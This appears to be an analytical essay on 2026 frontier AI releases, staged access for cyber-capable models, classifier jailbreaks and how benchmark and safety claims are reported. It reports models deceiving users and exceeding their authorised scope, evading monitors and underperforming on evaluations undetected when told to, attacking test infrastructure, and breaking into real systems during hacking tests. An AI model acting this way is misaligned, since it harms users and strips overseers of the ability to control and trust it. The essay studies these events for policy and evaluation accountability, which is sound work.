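Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the previous few weeks, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

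Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public warning.

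AISI's outside test supported the decision to hold Mythos Preview back. The model completed an average of 22 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the next best model managed 16, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

Anthropic said it would make the model generally available only after developing safeguards that could detect and block its most dangerous outputs. It set no target for how many flaws defenders should have fixed by then. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards yet.

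One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had found that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day for Glasswing partners only. The two differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each conversation. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead of Fable 5 if the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival. The user is told when this happens. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

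The evidence for the release was substantial but incomplete. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. That result deserved more weight, because a tester who gets part of the way in a short time may well succeed with more time. Anthropic thinks that no developer can prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them in use, and it began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days to help detect them. The plan is sensible, but it depends on how quickly Anthropic notices an attack, which tests of the classifiers alone can't establish.

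Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company dropped the policy the day after launch, when researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits like these make outside testing less reliable, because researchers who unknowingly test a weakened model will underestimate what the model can do without the limits.

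#### Nineteen days offline

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

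When Anthropic tested the technique, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and cutting off every user was disproportionate. This account comes from Anthropic, which lost sales, though it says government testers at CAISI also judged its safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

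Anthropic shut off the model within hours, but it could not do so selectively because it didn't know enough about its users. Defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 also lost access, and the first of them regained it only after the government approved their access on 26 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer that might have to withdraw a model from some people should at least decide in advance how to keep it available to vetted defenders.

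### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned the public about Astra on 7 August 2026, four weeks before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded only the night before the warning that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. A model is rated Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

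OpenAI acted before settling the doubt. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its testing environments, and monitored the model's written reasoning during training and evaluation. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions and restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same document that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, giving each model the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

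Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, which counted against releasing it. It behaved better than Sol in tests, but OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which made one of the main ways of checking its behaviour less reliable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings on the day of release, when it had strong commercial reasons to leave them out.

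The limited release began on 3 September, with wider access due within days. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and it planned to extend that access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for at least 63 days before Fable 5 reached the public. Most defenders got no comparable early access to Astra, since OpenAI planned to sell the ordinary version widely while it was still expanding defenders' access to the full one. This does little harm if the safeguards hold, because attackers do not get the hacking ability either. But if the safeguards fail, most defenders will have had no head start with the model. The August notice gave them 27 days to prepare in other ways, such as installing overdue updates, but they could not use Astra to search their own systems.

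### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

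Trusted access would not have fixed these failures. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. People who hand long tasks to an agent depend on an honest account of what it did.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's final check can stop a commercially important product, even weeks before launch. It is weaker evidence that the check is reliable, because outsiders learn about the models it stops only if somebody tells them. OpenAI confirmed this decision after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. A late stop also means staff have been working with a deceptive model for some time, which is another reason to test before internal use.

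### When a delay gives defenders a head start

Holding back a model that can hack software protects people only if defenders fix the flaws it finds, and users install the fixes, before a comparable model becomes widely available. An open-weight model counts as available, as does a hosted model whose safeguards have failed, but a hosted model with effective safeguards does not.

Suppose vetted defenders get a model on 1 January and an equally good open model appears on 1 July. Checking and reporting a flaw takes a month, writing the repair takes two weeks, and users need two more months to install it, which makes three and a half months in all. Defenders must therefore find a flaw by mid-March for users to have the repair by 1 July. If they find one on 1 May, users won't all be protected until mid-August, six weeks after the open model appears.

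The two weeks come from Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, and the other figures are invented. They also assume that someone starts each repair immediately, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software have a backlog. If maintainers can repair *r* flaws a month, the head start is *H* months and installation takes *d* months, they can protect users from roughly *r* × (*H* − *d*) flaws before the head start ends. With 100 repairs a month, a six-month head start and two months for installation, that comes to 400, even if the model has found thousands. Doubling the repair rate would raise the total to 800, as would holding the model back for four more months.

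Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found in open-source software shows how long the queue has become. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sorted the 7,349 entries it held on 2 November 2026, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the results.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
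| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 12%, or 629 out of 5,087. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have since published a repair, and that the ledger marks only 217 of these as fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement for its own products.

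Even the more favorable figure implies a long wait. The dashboard showed 421 repairs in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so maintainers were completing about 100 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, since more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September and some are false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything.

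False alarms take up maintainers' scarce time, just as real flaws do. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as non-vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to send reports more slowly.

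The ledger leaves out flaws that partners fix in their own software, where the head start seems to have worked much better. According to Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than the ledger marks as fixed for all open-source projects together. Mozilla employs people who know the code and can change it the same day, while an open-source volunteer may first have to work out whether a stranger's report is real.

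Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Eight months after Glasswing began, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5. Five weeks before that, maintainers had repaired an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them. Defenders have probably lost their head start on most of the remaining flaws, although K3.1 Pro's success on a simulated network does not prove that it would find them.

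VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and has so far found that attackers exploited two of them. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also produce few attacks, and for most of the period covered, nobody could download a comparable model.

The clearest improvement would be to spend more on fixing flaws. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in model usage credits as it donated to open-source security groups. Some partners use the model to write fixes, but Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people could check only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidate flaws. A model that finds flaws faster adds to this backlog, and paying experienced programmers to check reports and write fixes would have reduced it.

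### Objections to staging

Staged release can fail when access leaks. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. The risk grows with the number of partners. If each organisation independently had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. One unauthorised group is far less dangerous than an open release, and a developer that hosts the model can close the account once it notices. The risk is a good reason to widen access in batches and check each organisation's security first, as Anthropic says it did in June.

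**Rivals catch up.** Just Security argues that restricting a model only gains time, because other American and Chinese companies will soon have similar ones. That is true, but people repairing software need that time. The objection is stronger when nobody can do much with the time, as with GPT-2, and it may apply to biology too. A software company can send a repair to a billion computers in a week, but vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. For biological dangers, a developer may have to rely mainly on strong safeguards and on keeping the weights private.

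**Chosen partners gain commercially.** CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both got Mythos Preview before many of their competitors. Just Security expects organisations without access to move to services run by the few large companies that have it, and notes that European governments were left out at first. The defence is that billions of people use the partners' software, so repairing it protects far more people than the partners. This justifies giving Microsoft early access to search Windows for flaws, but not letting a partner use the head start to build products its rivals can't match. A developer could limit early access to defensive work, share what partners learn, and offer the partners' direct competitors the same terms.

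**The selection criteria are not public.** In June, Anthropic said that a successful attack on its new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. It also mentioned security requirements without listing them, so a rejected hospital software company could not tell what it lacked. The risk that detailed rules would help an impostor write a convincing application does not justify concealing the general standard, the number of organisations turned away or the way to appeal. Anthropic moved some way towards an open process on 6 October, when it replaced Glasswing with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

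**The developer decides whether its own model can be released.** Anthropic decided that Fable 5's safeguards were ready a week after writing that they did not yet exist, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and cleared it for release in the same document. Both companies stood to make a lot of money from these decisions. Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details of the flaws (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

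Anthropic can't publish an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, so for each finding in the ledger it first publishes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when the details are later revealed, anyone can compute the hash again to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The hash can't show whether a flaw is serious. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

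An outside judge would be better placed to decide on a release, but only if it has the evidence and explains its decisions. Anthropic complained that the order of 12 June gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) nevertheless accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Until such a process exists, a developer can go some way towards it by publishing its release conditions before testing starts and letting outside evaluators say publicly whether the model met them.

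## What makes a capability claim accurate

OpenAI relied mostly on test scores to judge Astra safe enough to release and to call it the world's most intelligent model. To produce a score, evaluators run a model on a fixed set of tasks and count its correct answers. The developer turns the counts into percentages, decides which to publish and writes a sentence about them, which journalists shorten into a headline.

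A capability claim is accurate if the evidence supports what an ordinary reader will take it to mean, which is roughly the standard in advertising law. A headline can therefore be inaccurate even if the score it reports is correct. A manager who reads that a model scored 99.9% on a test of learning unfamiliar games may expect it to learn unfamiliar office work. If the test can't support that expectation, the developer should say so.

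### The choice of test

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that can take specialist mathematicians days to solve. Each problem has a definite answer that its author already knows.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested the same model on 68 conjectures from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures.

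Both results are impressive. Settling even two open conjectures for a few hundred dollars each would have astonished mathematicians a few years earlier. But readers who saw only the 97.6% might think Astra could do nearly all of a mathematician's job, and those who saw only the 3% might think it was bad at mathematics.

OpenAI's own launch table gives some reason to doubt that Astra was the world's most intelligent model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. OpenAI deserves credit for including tests that its model lost. Astra led on most of the others, so OpenAI could accurately have called it "the best model on most of the tests we ran."

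### Test material in the training data

A model can do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a particular problem for tests of hacking ability. After a company repairs a software flaw, people publish descriptions of the flaw, the repair itself and sometimes a working attack, and all of this may be in the training data of later models.

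Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the Chrome flaws in that test were already public. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in the same part of the browser. Astra scored 39.0% on the newer test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

The drop is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because the newer flaws may just be harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol grew from about 1.3 times Sol's score to about seven times. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have learned from published descriptions. So the ability is real, but 100% probably overstates how reliably Astra can attack a flaw it hasn't seen before.

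OpenAI put the 100% in the first lines of its announcement and the 39.0% in a table much further down. The 39.0% is the newer result and should have come first, or at least alongside the 100%. OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so most buyers could not reproduce either score.

### Two correct scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the test, ran Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

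The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a game when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands, standard harness | Cost in thousands, Provider Adapter |
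|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than effort did. With the adapter and the lowest effort setting, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points and cost less to run.

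Both 62.7% and 99.9% are correct. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with another company's model under the same conditions. The higher score shows what Astra can do with features that OpenAI sells alongside it, so it is more useful to a customer who plans to use them.

OpenAI had argued for its settings before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers noticed that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens. This is a good argument for reporting the higher score, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them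 that way.

If a new model is tested with a custom harness, the older models in the comparison should get the same help. In the launch table, OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, which came from the standard harness. A footnote explained that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness but didn't mention that Sol had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. The article admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

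ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with clear labels. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is not claiming the model is AGI.

### How many attempts

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI reported both sets of scores and used the single-attempt scores in its main table, which is the more cautious choice.

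If Sol's attempts had been independent, four attempts per task would have solved about 96% of the tasks (1 − 0.441⁴). They solved 68.7%, so Sol must have failed repeatedly at many of the same tasks. A developer therefore can't calculate a four-attempt score from a single-attempt score, or the reverse, and has to measure both.

The right score to quote depends on whether the user can recognise success. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked and can try again if it failed, so the relevant score is the success rate over several attempts. A small business that asks for a summary of a contract may be unable to tell which of four summaries is correct, so the single-attempt score is the one that matters to it.

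### How much one problem is worth

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public, and that scores normally cover only the 41 private ones. Each problem is therefore worth about 2.4 percentage points, and Astra's 97.6% matches 40 out of 41.

Another 41 problems of the same kind might have gone slightly differently. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest formula runs past 100% when a score is this high, so statisticians often use Wilson's instead. With *n* = 41 problems, *p* = 40/41 and *z* = 1.96, it is

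(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.935 ± 0.061,

or roughly 87.4% to 99.6%.

Fable 5.1's score of 87.8% corresponds to 36 of 41 problems. Both models faced the same problems, so only those that one model solved and the other missed help to compare them. In the case most favourable to Astra, there were four such problems and Astra solved them all. One of two equally able models would solve all four one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). Astra may well be better at mathematics, but this test alone is weak evidence for it.

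The interval also doesn't account for errors in the test itself. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. It corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, so scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see part of it, so contamination is again a concern. In the older version, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI held back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference could be chance. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the held-back ones too, and OpenAI's access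 can't explain much of its score.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and withhold the weaker results. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

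Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality even if the versions are identical. Suppose Meta's 27 versions were all equally good, and luck typically moved each rating up or down by 10 points (a standard error of 10). The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect, but they report it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the live experiment is better evidence. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

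"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. Testing many versions is a normal part of development, and it misleads people only when the company hides how many it tried.

#### The changes to Astra's launch page

OpenAI changed several of the scores it published with Astra within hours of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78%, a difference of four problems, then rose to 83% and later returned to 87.8%. Sol's score on the newer exploit test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning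 level that customers couldn't buy, before OpenAI restored the original figure.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card had "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and setup. It said it had made the changes to give its best estimate of what customers would get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also thought late changes were normal.

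The edits are poor evidence of deliberate manipulation. OpenAI reversed several of them, and others raised Anthropic's scores on a medical test. But "a few percentage points" is a large change when the rate is 4.2%, since a drop of about two points makes the model look twice as reliable. OpenAI also made the changes without a public note. Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score. Epoch AI already keeps a dated log of corrections for FrontierMath.

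The complaints continued into October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers attributed Astra's records to heavy optimisation of its prompts. OpenAI partly answers this criticism on its launch page for one coding test, FrontierCode. It publishes the extra instructions it gave Astra, notes that they resemble those in its Codex product, and states that it did not tune them for the test. Other developers could usefully publish their instructions too, since anyone could then rerun the test without them and see how much they helped.

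### Claims of discovery

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

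Searching the literature that well was useful, and an accurate post would have been good publicity. The mistake arose partly because "found" can mean either locating a solution or devising one. Emailing Bloom before posting would probably have prevented it.

Anthropic's dispute is harder to judge. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in Copenhagen, responded that his unpublished doctoral work had described it first, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he called Claude's result "essentially the same finding". His team had also shared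 its work with Claude.

Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to a September report in *The New York Times*, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

A search of published papers would have caught Weil's error but could not have found Mestre's thesis. So Anthropic could fairly say that it knew of no earlier description, as long as it corrected the record when someone produced one. The claim that Claude led the work needs different evidence. Anthropic could publish the instructions its staff gave the agents and mark where a person chose what to pursue.

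People can also credit the wrong model. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. The proof showed what OpenAI could do, but customers who paid for Astra did not get the model that produced it.

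### Safety claims

A developer that says its model is safe should meet the same standard. OpenAI reported that Astra went outside its authorised target in 0% of the tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, but its launch table doesn't give the number of tests. Readers need that number because a model that passes *n* independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000.

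OpenAI also reported different figures for Sol, 56% on 1 September and 48% two days later, on what look like versions of the same test. The tasks or settings may have changed, but OpenAI didn't explain the difference in either announcement.

Anthropic's main safety claim is a written judgment. In August 2026, it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

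Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined that part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

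Anthropic's "low" rating may have been right, but for reasons that won't last. If the models were safe mostly because of what they couldn't do, the next big improvement in capability will make the rating much less reassuring. Anyone who quotes it should give its date and the models it covers.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A right of veto is a problem even when the company doesn't use it, because the public may never hear about the reviews it blocks and would then see only the favourable ones, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena saw only the best of Meta's versions.

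METR got more access and better terms for its next assessment, in November, and this time it could say publicly whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers have to take much of this on trust, though they know how much is missing.

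### Disclosures that hurt the discloser

OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol also bears on Astra's capability scores. OpenAI reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it did so without the monitors noticing. A model that can hide its ability may be more capable than its scores suggest. Astra was following instructions, however, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. Few outsiders could have discovered the monitoring problem themselves.

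Anthropic has made similar admissions. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it lowered its own February verdict when it found out. Anthropic also accepts, in the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026), that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

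Anthropic also corrected a count that was too low because it covered only the transcripts the company had searched. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

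Anthropic was less careful when it explained the incidents to Congress. According to criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the models to the internet, and later retracted this. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they discounted the evidence that the systems were real.

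Critics should blame a company for a fault but still give it credit for reporting the fault. If admitting a problem hurts a developer more than staying silent would, the developer has an incentive to look less hard for problems.

### What a sound claim states

Astra's best-known score shows what a complete claim would contain. Most of the information such a claim needs was already public in September 2026, but readers had to collect it from several places.

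| What to state | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Exact model | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort |
| Conditions | Semi-private games, with private reasoning kept between moves and long records condensed |
| Cost | $18,817 for the run |
| Comparison | 62.7% with the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% |
| Uncertainty | 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort settings, plus the number of games and the variation between repeated runs |
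| Known failures | Much weaker results without retained reasoning; no evidence about open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and goals |
| Who checked it | ARC Prize, which designed the test and ran the model |
| Corrections | A dated public log of every change to the figure and the reason for it |

A developer that reports a cost should say what it covers, whether the cost is for running a test or training a model. The training cost that DeepSeek published for its V3 model, for example, covered only the final training run. For ARC-AGI-3, it would also help to compare the cost with the roughly $13 per game that ARC Prize paid its human players.

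An accurate announcement can still be readable. The details can go in the system card, provided the headline includes the condition that changes the result most. For Astra, it would have been enough for the headline to give the results as 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% without them.

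## Declaring that general intelligence has arrived

On the day OpenAI released Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. He didn't say what would count as AGI, so nobody could check this. The model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 is a much smaller claim, and anyone can check it against ARC Prize's published results.

### Who said what in September 2026

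A week earlier, on an earnings call on 26 August, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the industry had already achieved AGI for many tasks, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) ("Altman's last battle: AGI delivered in four months"). He added that people in the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. "AGI for many tasks" is a strange idea, since researchers used to call systems that can do some tasks but not others "narrow AI".

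In a podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Sources' *Trailer* for the podcast gives the release date as 1 September, two days before Astra's launch.

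Brockman briefed reporters on 3 September. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

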